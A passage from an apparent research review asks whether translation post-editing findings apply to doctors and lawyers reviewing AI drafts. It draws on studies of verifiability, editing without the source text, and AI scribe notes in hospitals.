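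In one of the news examples, the editor left an error in the draft. The article reports that the footballer Paulinho has signed for Barcelona, and the machine draft and the edited version both give the price as "an undisclosed fee". The text the editor had doesn't mention a fee, and another summary of the same article puts it at 40 million euros. The editor could see the whole article, but she would have had to read all of it to confirm that it didn't mention a fee, whereas a translator would have had to check only one sentence.

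The human-written drafts of the Reddit summaries were the short versions that people had attached to their own posts, and many included details that weren't in the post. Editors took significantly longer to correct these drafts than other participants took to write summaries from scratch, and the edited summaries were worse. This is what we would expect from the argument about checking when reviewers can't find a claim in the source, although many of these drafts were also badly written, which would slow anyone down.

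The amount of editing was a poor guide to the quality of the draft. The correlation between the two was −0.05 for Reddit and −0.2 for news, where 0 means no relationship and −1 means that worse drafts always received more edits. One participant ignored the drafts, and another rewrote every one in their own style. Minder and colleagues found that ranking three translation systems by edit rate gave the correct order, but that is an easier test, because an average over many drafts can separate good systems from bad ones even when the edit rate of a single draft is almost no guide to its quality.

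The study is a limited guide to medicine and law. The source texts averaged fewer than 250 words, so writing from scratch was easy and there was little time to save. Pegasus is much weaker than current language models. The participants could write, but half of those who summarised news said they lacked background knowledge, and the people who rated the summaries were not experts either. Lai and colleagues say it is unclear how their results apply to medical or legal documents.

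Even so, the result is some evidence against the view that post-editing findings apply to all fluent drafts. People who edited drafts with a short source text in full view did worse on one of two kinds of text than people who wrote from scratch.

### The view that it depends on the task

Proponents of the third view accept much of this argument but reject the division between translators on one side and doctors and lawyers on the other. They think whether the findings carry over depends on how easily a reviewer can verify each claim. On this view, a lawyer checking a summary of testimony that cites a page number for every statement is in much the same position as a translator, but a lawyer checking an argument about an unsettled point of law is not.

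An early version of this view appears in work on clinical notes by Moramarco, Savkov and colleagues (2021), in *A preliminary study on evaluating Consultation Notes with Post-Editing*. They suspected that post-editing was rare in summarisation because the editor has to read the whole document anyway, which may remove the advantage of having a draft. A doctor correcting the note of her own consultation doesn't have this problem, since she was there. (In their small trial, doctors edited notes faster than they wrote them in almost every case.)

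The best-developed version comes from research on whether people make better decisions when an AI explains its advice. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. Its main example is a maze. If a program reports only that the maze has a way out, the user has to trust it or solve the maze herself. If the program also draws the path, she can check whether it crosses a wall. It doesn't matter whether the drawn path reflects how the program found its answer.

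Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies and classify each by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In all five cases where it did, the person and the AI together outperformed either alone. They also did so in three of the other 24, but in those three, people did just as well when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. However, Fok and Weld did the classifying themselves after the results were known, and the five successes involved mazes, trivia and other questions with definite answers, rather than correcting a document.

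Some of their other examples apply well to AI drafts. A highlighted sentence from a reliable source can prove where Einstein was born, but highlighted phrases from a film review can't prove the review is favourable, because the rest may be damning. Similarly, a quotation from a judgment can show that the court used certain words, but a lawyer may need to read much more to know whether the court endorsed them.

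Checking the evidence for an answer also doesn't always show whether the answer is right. If a program answers that a maze has a way out but gives a path that crosses a wall, the answer is badly supported, but there may still be another way out. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a valid path to one of them doesn't show that it is the nearest. Similarly, a citation in a brief can show that a case supports the argument, but not that there is no stronger case on the other side.

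Fok and Weld connect this to older psychological research on groups, which distinguishes tasks with a demonstrably correct answer from matters of judgement. An answer is demonstrable only if the people who couldn't find it know enough to recognise it when they see it. So how easy a claim is to verify depends on the reviewer as well as the document. A specialist may see at once that a dose is wrong, while a trainee would have to look it up.

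Experiments provide evidence that people skip checks because of the effort involved. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) ran five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations did not reduce how often people accepted wrong answers on easy mazes, but they did on harder ones, because following the explanation was much less work than solving the maze. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanations were easier to check, or when correct answers paid more. The effect of pay is a reason to hope that professionals with a licence at stake will check more than the formula suggests.

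A more recent experiment, reported in *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), is closer to the review of AI drafts. Irons, Cooper and colleagues asked 162 members of the public to judge statements that an AI had supposedly extracted from popular science articles. About 30% of the statements were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that a search program ranked most relevant, and a third had a language model's explanation of why the statement was right or wrong.

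| What people could check against | Seconds per judgement | Statements accepted | Wrong statements caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 71.5% | about 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 64.7% | about 81% |
| Language model's explanation | 25.4 | 86.5% | about 40% |

(The last column is an estimate worked out from the average accuracy and acceptance rates that Irons and colleagues report. They confirm that the group with explanations was significantly worse at spotting wrong statements.)

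The paragraphs made checking more than a quarter faster, with no sign that people caught fewer errors. This supports the third view. The explanations made checking faster still, but people then missed most of the errors. Faster checking therefore helps only if the reviewer is looking at the evidence itself. A second AI's opinion of the draft may be quick to read, but it gives the reviewer another claim to verify.

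Irons and colleagues also found that people were less accurate on statements that combined information from several parts of the article, such as its main finding, than on simple facts, such as the location of a study. On the combined statements, the group with the full article was significantly more accurate than the group with explanations. It also scored higher than the group with paragraphs, but that difference was not significant. A few retrieved passages may thus be enough to check a date in a discharge summary but not a sentence that sums up three weeks of treatment. However, the participants had no stake in the result, and professionals might be more careful.

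The most serious objection to the third view, that it depends on the task, comes from the translation studies. The professionals in *QE4PE* could easily check every sentence against the source and usually settle whether it contained an error, yet on average they left more than half of the planted errors uncorrected. Having the source text beside the draft makes an error easy to confirm, but the reviewer must first think to check that sentence. Easy checks may be necessary for safe review but far from sufficient.

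The view is also easy to defend after the fact, because anyone can explain a missed error by saying that the check must have taken too long. To test it properly, researchers would have to time the checks first and use those times to predict which errors editors would miss. They could also take the source text away from translators. If being able to check against the source is what matters, translators should miss many more accuracy errors but catch about as many fluency errors as before. If they miss about as many of both kinds as before, the lack of a source text is a poor reason to treat doctors and lawyers differently from translators.

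## How much translators rely on the source text to find errors

Researchers have several times had editors work without the source text, partly because people who know only one language would be easier to find than translators, and perhaps cheaper. In *Repairing Texts*, Krings and Koby challenged the idea that this would save companies much money.

Two studies seem to conflict on how much translators need the source text to find errors, but they counted different things. In the more recent study, nearly all the errors looked detectable from the translation alone, though the study is weaker evidence than its main figure suggests. In the older one, translators who edited without the source left more than seven times as many content errors as those who had it.

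### The 98% figure

Picinini and Castilho (2025), in *Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, had four professional translators judge machine translations of travel reviews and eBay help pages from English into Brazilian Portuguese. There were 124 English sentences, 83 of them translated by two systems. The translators first saw only the Portuguese, with the whole document for context, and marked each error as major or minor. A week later they judged the same translations again with the English beside them.

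On average, translators reported a similar number of errors with and without the English source text. For one set of texts, they reported 24 without the English and 29 with it. For the other set, they reported 43 both times for the weaker system, and 15 without the English and 13 with it for the better system. The translators felt they needed less time without the English. Picinini and Castilho then sorted 333 of the reported errors by whether a reader could detect them from the Portuguese alone.

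| Errors | Detectable without the source | Not detectable without it |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 182 | 2 |
| Major | 143 | 6 |
| All | 325 (98%) | 8 (2%) |

The 98% is therefore a judgement about what a reader could have spotted. The paper sometimes describes these 325 as errors the translators did identify without the source, but its counts show that individual translators can't have done that well. In one set of texts, a translator marked 6 errors without the English and 17 with it. Across all the texts, the four translators marked 338 errors when they had the English, slightly more than the 333 the researchers sorted. Even if those 338 included every error they had marked a week earlier without the English, the translators, each working alone, would have found at most 88% of them that first time.

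The real share is probably lower, because similar totals can be made up of different errors. One translator marked 29 errors in the weaker system's output without the English source and only 13 with it. At least 16 of the earlier complaints had disappeared, either because the translator could see from the English that the wording was right or because the translator was less thorough the second time.

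The counting method also gives more weight to obvious errors. All four translators judged the same texts, so the same mistake could be counted up to four times, once for each translator who noticed it. Errors that nobody noticed, even with the English text, weren't counted.

The errors that translators needed the source to find are more informative than the percentage. A mountain ridge that was "steep" in English became "incredible" in Portuguese. A link to "guest order details" lost the word "details". One help page said that people can usually buy cheaper items without an account but need one to bid in an auction. The translation dropped the sentence about auctions, and the remaining text still made sense.

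An editor who fixed every error detectable without the source would have left only these eight errors, six of them major. With so few errors, that proportion could be chance, but it shows how a count of all errors can obscure their severity.

Picinini and Castilho suggest that their method would suit text written by generative AI, since it exists in only one language. There is reason to expect a lower figure for such text, because many of the detectable errors were typical of translation. One system used three different Portuguese words for the Great Wall of China, including the one for an interior wall. In instructions for buying on eBay as a guest, "guest" was translated with the word for a hotel guest. A language model that summarises an English chart in English has no foreign word to mistranslate, so its errors are more likely to resemble the "incredible" error than the "hotel guest"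 one.

### Editing without the source

Judging a translation also differs from correcting one. *Monolingual post-editing* (Nitzke, 2016) reports an experiment with 12 professional translators and 12 translation students who worked from English into German. Each person translated two short texts from scratch, edited two Google translations with the English in view, and edited two more without it. Nitzke counted surface mistakes, such as spelling and grammar, separately from content mistakes, which a reader can find only by checking the English.

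| Task | Surface mistakes per text | Content mistakes per text |
|---|---|---|
| Translating from scratch | 1.47 | 0.61 |
| Editing with the source | 1.56 | 0.30 |
| Editing without the source | 1.30 | 2.23 |

This closely matches what the source-text argument predicts. Without the English text, people left about as many surface mistakes as with it, but more than seven times as many content mistakes. One English text said that the Sudanese government included a minister charged with crimes against humanity. In one participant's German version, the government had been invited to a ministerial meeting on human-rights violations, which a German reader would have had no reason to doubt.

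Nitzke found no significant correlation between the participants' translation experience and the number of content mistakes they made without the source text.

Participants also researched fewer words or phrases when they edited without the English source, an average of 1.4 per text compared with 2.8 when they had it, but each one took more look-ups (2.7 against 1.5). Some participants translated the German back into English with Google Translate to guess what the original had said.

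The machine translations date from 2012 and were much rougher than current ones. Participants made some of the content mistakes because they had to guess what a garbled sentence meant, which editors of fluent drafts would rarely have to do. The sevenfold increase may therefore be too high for today's drafts. However, editors can easily see that something is wrong with a garbled sentence. The experiment also provides little evidence about omissions, since the texts edited without the source averaged only 0.16 pieces of missing information each.

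A smaller study found a similar but weaker pattern. Mitchell, Roturier and O'Brien (2013), in *Community-based post-editing of machine-translated content*, had users of an IT support forum edit machine-translated posts with and without the English source text. According to Nitzke, the German editors made 70% of segments more fluent with the source and 67% without it. They brought 56% of segments closer to the English meaning with the source, but only 43% without it. Without the source, they moved a further 28% of segments away from the English meaning. Only four people edited in each language, and their results varied a lot.

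In Koehn (2010), in *Enabling Monolingual Translators*, ten students who knew neither Arabic nor Chinese corrected English machine translations of eight news stories. The Arabic and Chinese sentences were on the screen, but the students couldn't read them. On average they got 35% of the Arabic sentences and 28% of the Chinese ones right, while professional translators scored 61% and 66%. The source accounts for only part of this gap, because the professionals' versions were ordinary translations by people who knew both languages, not edited drafts. (Having the source didn't make the professionals infallible either. One of them turned 243 mm of rain in Mumbai into 243 cm.)

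On the Arabic stories, the best three students did as well as the weakest professional. One badly garbled sentence about a football tournament was supposed to mean that the next match, against Colombia, would probably be the last for the United States and its goalkeeper. One student worked this out, but another wrote that both teams would probably reach the final. Koehn concludes that general language skills and subject knowledge are very important.

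In *Monolingual Post-Editing by a Domain Expert is Highly Effective for Translation Triage*, Schwartz (2014) tested how well a subject expert could correct a machine translation without knowing the source language. An English speaker who knew the field but no French edited the machine translation of a French scientific article, which had 241 segments. For each segment, the expert recorded how confident they were that the English was right.

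The expert was confident about 209 segments and passed the other 32 to someone who knew French. A bilingual judge found 202 of the 209 completely correct. Four of the other seven had minor faults, and two contained phrases that were wrong in English as well as in meaning. The last omitted a clause from the French but read perfectly well.

This is the best evidence that a specialist can do without the source for most of a text, but it comes from one expert working on one article. The expert also had translations of every segment from three different systems, and any disagreement between them was a warning of a possible error. A doctor or lawyer normally gets one draft and so doesn't have this warning.

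### When translators look at the source

People can also ignore a source text that is in front of them. Eye tracking records which words someone looks at and for how long, so it can show when post-editors use the source.

*Translation Quality and Error Recognition in Professional Neural Machine Translation Post-Editing* (2019) reports an experiment in which 27 translators at the European Commission edited German machine translations of English texts. Some sentences contained a wrong function word, such as a preposition, a word with the wrong level of formality, or a mistranslated term. For example, one German sentence called for "fractures" instead of breaks during the working day. The translators had no dictionaries or other resources, so they could check the German only against the English.

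Translators spent longer on the English behind words they corrected than on the English behind correct words they left alone. They also read the English significantly longer for mistranslated terms than for wrong function words, and the difference for formality was smaller but also significant. However, the type of error did not significantly affect how long they looked at the wrong German word when they first came to it.

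One explanation is that translators often notice a problem in the translation and then check the source. Anyone who reads German can see that "fractures during the working day" is odd, and the translator can then use the English source to confirm the error and find the right meaning. Translators need the source less to correct a wrong preposition, because a fluent speaker already knows the right one.

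If translators work this way, they will miss plausible errors even with the source on the screen, because nothing prompts them to check it. That would help explain why the unaided professionals in *QE4PE* missed so many planted errors, and why editors in the highlighting trials caught more errors when those errors were highlighted.

The eye-tracking results don't prove this, because total reading times don't show whether a translator noticed a problem in the German before looking at the English, or how many sentences she approved without looking at the English. To find out, researchers could plant errors that make sense in the translation, like "incredible" for "steep", and record whether the people who missed them had read the source words.

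### Medical texts with a source

Translators and doctors might differ because medical content is harder to edit or because doctors lack a source text to check the draft against. Medical translation helps to separate these explanations. If post-editing findings don't apply to clinical drafts because the content is medical, they also shouldn't apply when a translator edits a medical text with the source beside it.

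The findings from machine translation post-editing mostly hold. *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies for artificial intelligence-enabled translation of patient discharge instructions* (Brewster, Tse and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of translating 20 sets of instructions that doctors at a children's hospital had written for families. Professional linguists edited ChatGPT-4o's translations into six languages, while other linguists translated the same instructions from scratch. Editing took an average of 7.1 minutes per text, compared with 16.8 minutes for translating from scratch.

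Linguists, clinicians and family caregivers then rated the translations without knowing how each had been produced. In three languages, they rated the overall quality of the edited versions and the ordinary professional translations about the same. In the other three, they rated the edited versions higher. They preferred the edited version 46.5% of the time and the professional one 28.4%.

The averages don't show that linguists sometimes edited poor drafts quickly, even with the source text. The unedited drafts were worst in Armenian and Somali. Linguists spent 11.2 minutes on each Armenian draft, which was not significantly faster than translating from scratch, and raised the average quality rating from 2.4 to 3.9 out of 5, compared with 3.6 for the professional translations. They spent only 3.9 minutes on each Somali draft, against 21 minutes for a translation from scratch. The linguists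 who rated the edited Somali versions found them good, but less complete and less fluent than the professional ones, so the editors may have stopped too soon.

The instructions averaged only 75 words, so an editor could easily check a whole draft against the English. Brewster and colleagues also collected ratings rather than counting the errors that remained after editing. Their results support the prediction about speed, but can't show how many wrong doses or missing warnings the linguists let through.

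In *Machine Translation as an Academic Writing Aid for Medical Practitioners* (2017), Parra Escartín, O'Brien and colleagues asked five Spanish-speaking medical practitioners to correct Google Translate's English versions of their own Spanish papers. Because the practitioners had written the originals, they knew exactly what the English should say, but they were less sure of the language.

They made 3 to 11 edits per 100 words. A professional proofreader, who saw only the English, then made 15 to 24 more. Over half of the proofreader's edits were matters of preference, but the researchers classed about 8 per 100 words as essential. One practitioner with fairly weak English said the machine wrote better English than they did, which made its errors hard to find.

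So knowing the content does not help people see fluency errors. Most doctors and lawyers are unlikely to have trouble seeing them, because they correct AI drafts in a language they write every day.

In the experiment with medical papers, Parra Escartín and colleagues checked the practitioners' work before the proofreader saw it and found only about one missed essential edit per 100 words. They later classed several times as many of the proofreader's changes as essential. The definitions were not quite the same, because they judged the proofreader's edits on the English alone, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the number of retained errors counted depended heavily on who was looking.

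### What the source text adds

The source text barely helps translators find fluency errors, so findings about these errors should apply to doctors and lawyers whether or not they have a record to check. When an accuracy error clashes with the rest of the text or with what the reviewer knows, the source mainly helps the reviewer confirm the suspicion and find the right correction. A specialist can often manage without it, as Schwartz's expert did.

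Translators almost always need the source text to find omissions and accuracy errors that read plausibly. If a translation calls a steep ridge "incredible", someone reading only the translation can't tell that the ridge was steep. Nor can they tell that a sentence is missing if the page looks complete. Only someone who already knows the facts, such as a doctor who remembers the visit, has a substitute for the source.

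This partly supports the case against applying translation findings to doctors and lawyers. Taking the source away changes which errors go uncorrected, in the direction that proponents of that case expect. But the effect is narrower than they suggest, and translators who have the source still miss errors they don't think to check. The evidence fits the view that whether the findings apply depends on the task, provided that "task" includes the kind of error as well as the kind of document.

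It also affects how a hospital should test its reviewers. Suppose it gave half of them the recording of a visit and half only the AI draft, then counted every error left in the notes. If most of the errors could be spotted from the draft alone, the two groups would do almost equally well. The hospital would have to count wrong facts and omissions separately to see how much the recording helped.

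## Visit notes and summaries: clinical drafts that have a source

Many clinical drafts do have a source. A doctor correcting a visit note can compare it with her memory of the visit and sometimes with a recording or transcript. For a discharge summary, she has the patient's chart. But none of these matches the draft as closely as an English sentence matches its Italian translation.

A recording is much longer than the note. The facts behind one sentence may be scattered over a ten-minute conversation, and the patient may correct herself halfway through. A transcript is quicker to search, but speech recognition makes mistakes. In *For the record*, a review of software that drafts notes from conversations, O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) report that the software often mistranscribed or left out brief replies such as "mm-hm" and "uh-uh". The transcript may therefore not show whether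 the patient said yes or no.

The recording may also be gone. According to the review, some products keep the audio and transcript and others delete them, and automatic deletion is preferable where appropriate. If the doctor doubts a sentence after they are deleted, she can check it only against her memory.

Doctors can consult their memory faster than a recording, and it includes things that nobody said aloud, such as how ill the patient looked. But memory fades, and doctors don't always sign their notes promptly. Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018) looked at 217 documents that doctors had dictated in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*. Doctors signed half of them more than 23 hours after the typed text came back, and signed one after 146 days.

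A chart lasts longer, but it may contain weeks of entries by many people, and the doctor who signs the discharge summary may have written few of them.

The source also doesn't fully determine what the note should contain. O'Kane and colleagues report that when different products drafted notes of the same visit, only 35.8% of the statements were consistent. Two translations of the same sentence, by contrast, should make the same statement even if their wording differs.

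### Timing doctors as post-editors

In 2021, Moramarco and colleagues borrowed post-editing from machine translation to test whether drafts saved doctors time. Three primary care doctors listened to recordings of three mock consultations and noted the key symptoms. For each consultation, they then wrote the history and examination section of the note and edited three existing versions. Summarisation models had written two of these and the doctor in the recording had written the third, but the researchers told the editors that all three were machine-generated.

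| Consultation | Doctor | Writing | Editing model A's draft | Editing model B's draft | Editing the human note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 2:14 | 1:26 | 0:55 | 1:03 |
| 1 | B | 4:02 | 4:30 | 4:16 | 2:44 |
| 1 | C | 3:51 | 1:43 | 2:35 | 1:45 |
| 2 | A | 4:02 | 0:38 | 1:04 | 0:50 |
| 2 | B | 3:19 | 2:31 | 2:51 | 1:43 |
| 2 | C | 2:26 | 1:10 | 1:16 | 0:42 |
| 3 | A | 4:17 | 1:59 | 2:15 | 0:45 |
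| 3 | B | 4:21 | 4:04 | 3:32 | 4:17 |
| 3 | C | 3:53 | – | – | – |

(Times are in minutes and seconds.)

Editing a model's draft was faster than writing a note in 14 of 16 cases, and both exceptions came from Doctor B in the first consultation. On average, Doctor A needed 61% less time to edit a draft than to write a note, and Doctor B only 7% less. Moramarco and colleagues describe Doctor B as more meticulous. Doctor A changed a draft only when something was substantially wrong with it, while Doctor B edited extensively and reported more errors and omissions. How much time editing saves may therefore depend largely on how many faults the editor is willing to leave. The study can't show which doctor's approach was right, because nobody counted the errors that remained.

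The missing times for Doctor C make editing look better than it was. One doctor was so frustrated with a draft that they pasted in the note they had written from scratch, so the table leaves out what was probably the worst case for editing.

A more serious problem is that the doctors always wrote their own note first, so they had already decided what it should say before they saw a draft. The researchers acknowledge that this may have made editing faster, though it may also have slowed doctors down when a draft didn't match their style. The editing times therefore leave out some of the work a doctor would do if she started with the draft. One of the three also worried that editing, even if quicker, takes more mental effort than writing.

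Moramarco and colleagues think post-editing suits visit notes because the doctor who saw the patient doesn't have to go back to the source. Suppose writing a note takes four minutes and editing a draft takes two. The draft halves that doctor's time. A colleague who wasn't at the visit must first listen to the ten-minute recording, so the draft only reduces the total from 14 minutes to 12.

The three doctors in the experiment had not held the consultations, so they were in the colleague's position. The researchers had them listen to the consultations first and did not count that time. This setup reasonably imitates a doctor who has just seen the patient, but is less like one who signs her notes the next day.

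### What 1,425 edited notes add

A year later the same group ran a much larger experiment, reported in *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues, 2022). Five general practitioners listened to 57 mock consultations and edited five notes for each, four written by summarisation models and one by the doctor in the recording. The editors kept their own jottings on screen and could replay the audio. They also listed every incorrect statement and omission they found.

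| Average per note | Human note | Model draft |
|---|---|---|
| Editing time | 96.5 seconds | 136.4 seconds |
| Incorrect statements | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| Omissions | 3.9 | 6.6 |
| Length | 16.9 sentences | 21.5 sentences |

The model drafts contained three times as many incorrect statements as the human notes but took only 40 seconds longer to edit. Editors spent over a minute and a half even on a note by another doctor, so a fair part of the time probably goes on reading and on small changes they would make to any text.

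Editing time correlated strongly with the number of incorrect statements and omissions combined (0.8, where 1 would be a perfect match). The correlation with omissions alone (0.77) was higher than with incorrect statements alone (0.54), perhaps because typing in a missing fact takes longer than deleting a wrong one. However, the GPs compiled their lists of errors by copying from their own edits, so those who made more changes would be expected both to list more errors and to take longer. Errors they overlooked appear in neither figure. Both problems weaken the comparison with Lai and colleagues' work on news and Reddit summaries, where post-editing seems a much worse measure of draft quality because the researchers could learn almost nothing about the draft from the amount of editing.

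The five GPs often disagreed about what was wrong. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, they scored 0.54 for the number of incorrect statements and 0.37 for omissions. Both scores are below the usual minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions, which is about 0.67.

To find out why, the researchers had a senior clinician review two of the human notes. He agreed with the GPs that the first was wrong, because it recorded that the patient's wife and children had been vomiting, whereas the patient had mentioned only one child. He found no errors in the second. The GPs had marked several conditions in it as incorrect because the patient never mentioned them, but the doctor in the consultation had inferred them from what the patient did say.

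A recording can show whether the patient said something, but not whether the doctor's conclusion was justified. Translators also disagree about errors, but unlike doctors, they aren't supposed to add a diagnosis that the source only implies.

Some of the machine errors also have no close equivalent in translation. In 18 cases, the editors complained that a draft reported a symptom as fact when it had only been mentioned in conversation. In one, the doctor had mentioned tingling hands, but the patient had neither confirmed nor denied having them. A doctor who remembers asking about tingling might well leave the symptom in the draft.

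### How much doctors change in real notes

Hospitals now use this kind of software, often called an AI scribe, with real patients. In a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in 2024, 31 physicians used one to create 7,545 notes. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports editing figures from the software company for 960 of these notes. The company uses the same edit rate as translation researchers, except that it doesn't count shifts separately.

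The median note had an edit rate of 9%, and doctors signed 14.9% of the notes without editing them. Individual physicians' average edit rates ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. That range is wider than among the Dutch translators in *QE4PE*, but those translators all edited the same drafts, while the physicians saw different patients and worked in different specialties. The median was 8% in family practice and 34% in ear, nose and throat medicine, although the second figure comes from only 21 notes.

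The physicians also rated 356 drafts for errors, usually on the day of the visit. They found no problem in 68%. Omissions were the most common fault, in 18% of the drafts, followed by invented statements in 11.5%. About 5% contained an error that could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected. These ratings and the editing figures come from different samples of notes, but if doctors saw no error in about two-thirds of drafts and changed 85%, many of their changes can't have been corrections.

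The average edit rate hides how differently doctors edit from translators. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) compares drafts with final text for 62,811 sections of notes. Clinicians dropped 216,199 sentences, inserted 165,939 and replaced 52,542. That works out at more than three deleted sentences and more than two new ones per section, but less than one replacement. (A sentence that a doctor rewrote heavily may count as one deletion and one insertion.)

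A translator editing a machine draft rarely adds or deletes a whole sentence, because each sentence in the draft corresponds to one in the source. Doctors editing a draft note mostly decide what belongs in it. Findings about how well people correct a sentence may apply to the sentences doctors keep, but they don't cover how well doctors choose what to include.

### Adding in one hospital, cutting in another

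Doctors don't even edit in the same direction everywhere. Akhlaghi, Freeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, examined 248 notes from a hospital in Melbourne. The software generated about 44,500 words. The doctors added 18,140 words and deleted only 2,274, or about eight words added for each one removed. (These counts are approximate. They imply final notes of about 60,500 words in total, but the paper gives 54,140.)

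The researchers then used a language model to check whether the doctors' additions were already in the transcript, matching by meaning instead of exact words. Of 872 additions, 722 (83%) were in the transcript, but the software had left them out of the draft.

This is good evidence that doctors repair omissions, which translators editing without the source could hardly have done. The doctors had just seen the patient and knew what was missing. But the study doesn't show how many other omissions they missed, and some of the additions were probably details that another doctor would have left out.

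Clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, mainly shortened the AI drafts of their notes. Cho, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation*, compared 71,173 sections from the drafts and final notes of 241 clinicians to see whether they replaced everyday expressions such as "high blood pressure" with medical terms such as "hypertension". Everyday terms became 28% less frequent, but medical terms also became 29% less frequent.

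The researchers counted a replacement only if an everyday term disappeared from a section and the matching medical term from their dictionary newly appeared in it. They found 7,576 such replacements in 5.8% of the sections. Even this count probably overstates how often clinicians turned lay language into medical language, because the most frequent pairs included "therapy" becoming "treatment" and "medication" becoming "drug". "High blood pressure" became "hypertension" in only ten sections.

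Cho and colleagues also grouped 207 clinicians by how much terminology they changed. Most made moderate changes, 28 made very large changes, and four changed no terminology in any section. The groups did not differ significantly by specialty, which suggests that personal habit matters a great deal, as it does among translators.

### Which sections doctors edit, and why

Visit notes usually end with an assessment and plan, in which the doctor gives a diagnosis and says what should happen next. *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier analysis found that clinicians at Irvine edited most notes before signing them and edited this section most intensively. Cho and colleagues found 59% of term replacements in the assessment and plan, although it made up only 34% of the sections they studied. In Melbourne, the history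 of the patient's complaint and the management plan each received about 23% of the changes, and the doctor's impression of the case received 17%.

The assessment contains the doctor's own reasoning, but at the Melbourne hospital doctors had usually said that reasoning aloud and the software had left it out of the draft. Of the 154 additions that doctors made to the impression, 147 were already in the transcript. Doctors there could also dictate to the scribe, so they may have said more of their reasoning aloud than doctors elsewhere do.

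It is clearer what the edits are about. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) had eight coders classify 713 edits from 200 notes. An edit could belong to several categories.

| Subject of the edit | Share of edits |
|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and orders | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medication | 27.3% |
| Diagnosis | 25.9% |
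| Everyday versus medical wording | 7.2% |
| Abbreviations | 4.5% |
| Degree of certainty | 4.1% |

In one example, a clinician changed "Keppra one pump BID" to "Keppra 500 mg BID", giving a usable twice-daily dose of the epilepsy drug. In others, clinicians changed a hospital admission to an emergency department visit, and "due to" to "likely due to".

The coders had neither the recordings nor the clinicians' reasons, and they did not check whether the drafts were wrong, so this table does not establish that doctors mainly correct accuracy errors. An edit to a symptom might correct a mistake, add a detail or remove a true statement that the doctor considered irrelevant. *Actionable Feedback* (2026), a study of edits to assessments and plans, likewise found that comparing descriptions of what the clinician was trying to do worked better than comparing the draft with the edited text, because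 one stretch of changed text can contain several unrelated edits.

For *Clinicians' rationale*, Guo and colleagues interviewed 30 clinicians in early 2026 about why they edited. Seventeen mentioned protecting the accuracy of the record. More mentioned completeness and precision for their specialty (25), billing and legal requirements (25), or making the note professional and quick to read (26).

Some of the inaccuracies were serious. Drafts attributed a spouse's transplant to the patient, or included a discussion of another patient's chemotherapy because a nurse had come in to ask about it. The doctor who was there would recognize these errors at once.

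Many other edits had little to do with what anyone had said. One surgeon explained that an insurer might not approve an operation unless the note recorded a certain number of weeks of physical therapy. Another clinician had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus", as legal protection in case the patient did turn out to have it. A perfect summary of the conversation would still have needed these changes. A hospital that compared scribes by edit rate would partly be measuring how well each one met the demands of insurers and lawyers.

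Some clinicians had also begun to change the source. When a patient pointed at a rash, the clinician described it and said which arm it was on so that the software would pick it up. Some narrated their physical examinations for the same reason. This makes the recording a more complete record of the visit, whereas a translator can't add to an English leaflet in this way.

### How much time the drafts save

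Akhlaghi and colleagues estimate that the scribe saved 7.1 hours over the 248 notes, or 41%, but they did not time anyone. They calculated that an average typist would need 17.4 hours to type the final notes, compared with 10.3 hours for the software to generate the drafts and for doctors to read them and type their changes.

The estimate of about 1.7 minutes saved per note assumes that doctors read the draft at an ordinary speed and never stop to check anything. Checking for that long would cancel the saving. The estimate also assumes that a doctor writing from scratch would produce a note of the same length. But it leaves out the time doctors spend working out what to write, which a draft might reduce. The company that makes the scribe supplied it for the study and is listed among the authors' affiliations.

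*Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* reports a similar result from measured times at another institution. Doctors spent 73 seconds (28%) less on documentation when they used a scribe, which they did for 1,881 of 10,344 visits. The analysis accounted for differences between doctors, but the scribe was not assigned at random, so doctors may have chosen it for visits that were easier to document.

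The wider evidence points the same way, though less firmly. O'Kane and colleagues found that most before-and-after studies, which usually had no control group, reported less time spent on notes. In a trial of two commercial scribes, the changes were modest and only one product did better than usual care.

Editing seems to be faster than writing for visit notes, as predicted, though the gain is smaller than many translators get. That fits the argument about the effort of checking, since the doctor can check most of the note from memory. But the gain could also come from doctors not checking very much, and none of these timings distinguish between the two explanations.

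### The fall from 63.6% to 7.8%

Discussing clinicians who edit and approve AI drafts, O'Kane and colleagues write that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The figures come from a study by Zhou and colleagues, in which most of the reduction happened before doctors saw the text, so the overall drop doesn't show how many serious errors doctors catch when they review drafts.

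The 217 documents date from 2016. Doctors dictated them, speech recognition software turned the audio into text, and professional transcriptionists corrected it. The doctors then reviewed and signed the corrected text. To count the errors at each stage, the researchers made their own careful transcript of every recording.

| Stage | Documents with a clinically significant error | Number of such errors |
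|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 63.6% | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 14.7% | 41 |
| After the doctor | 7.8% | 21 |

Transcriptionists removed 427 of the 468 errors, or 91%. Doctors then removed about half of the remaining 41. The percentages the review quotes are shares of documents with at least one such error, so they don't measure how many errors anyone caught.

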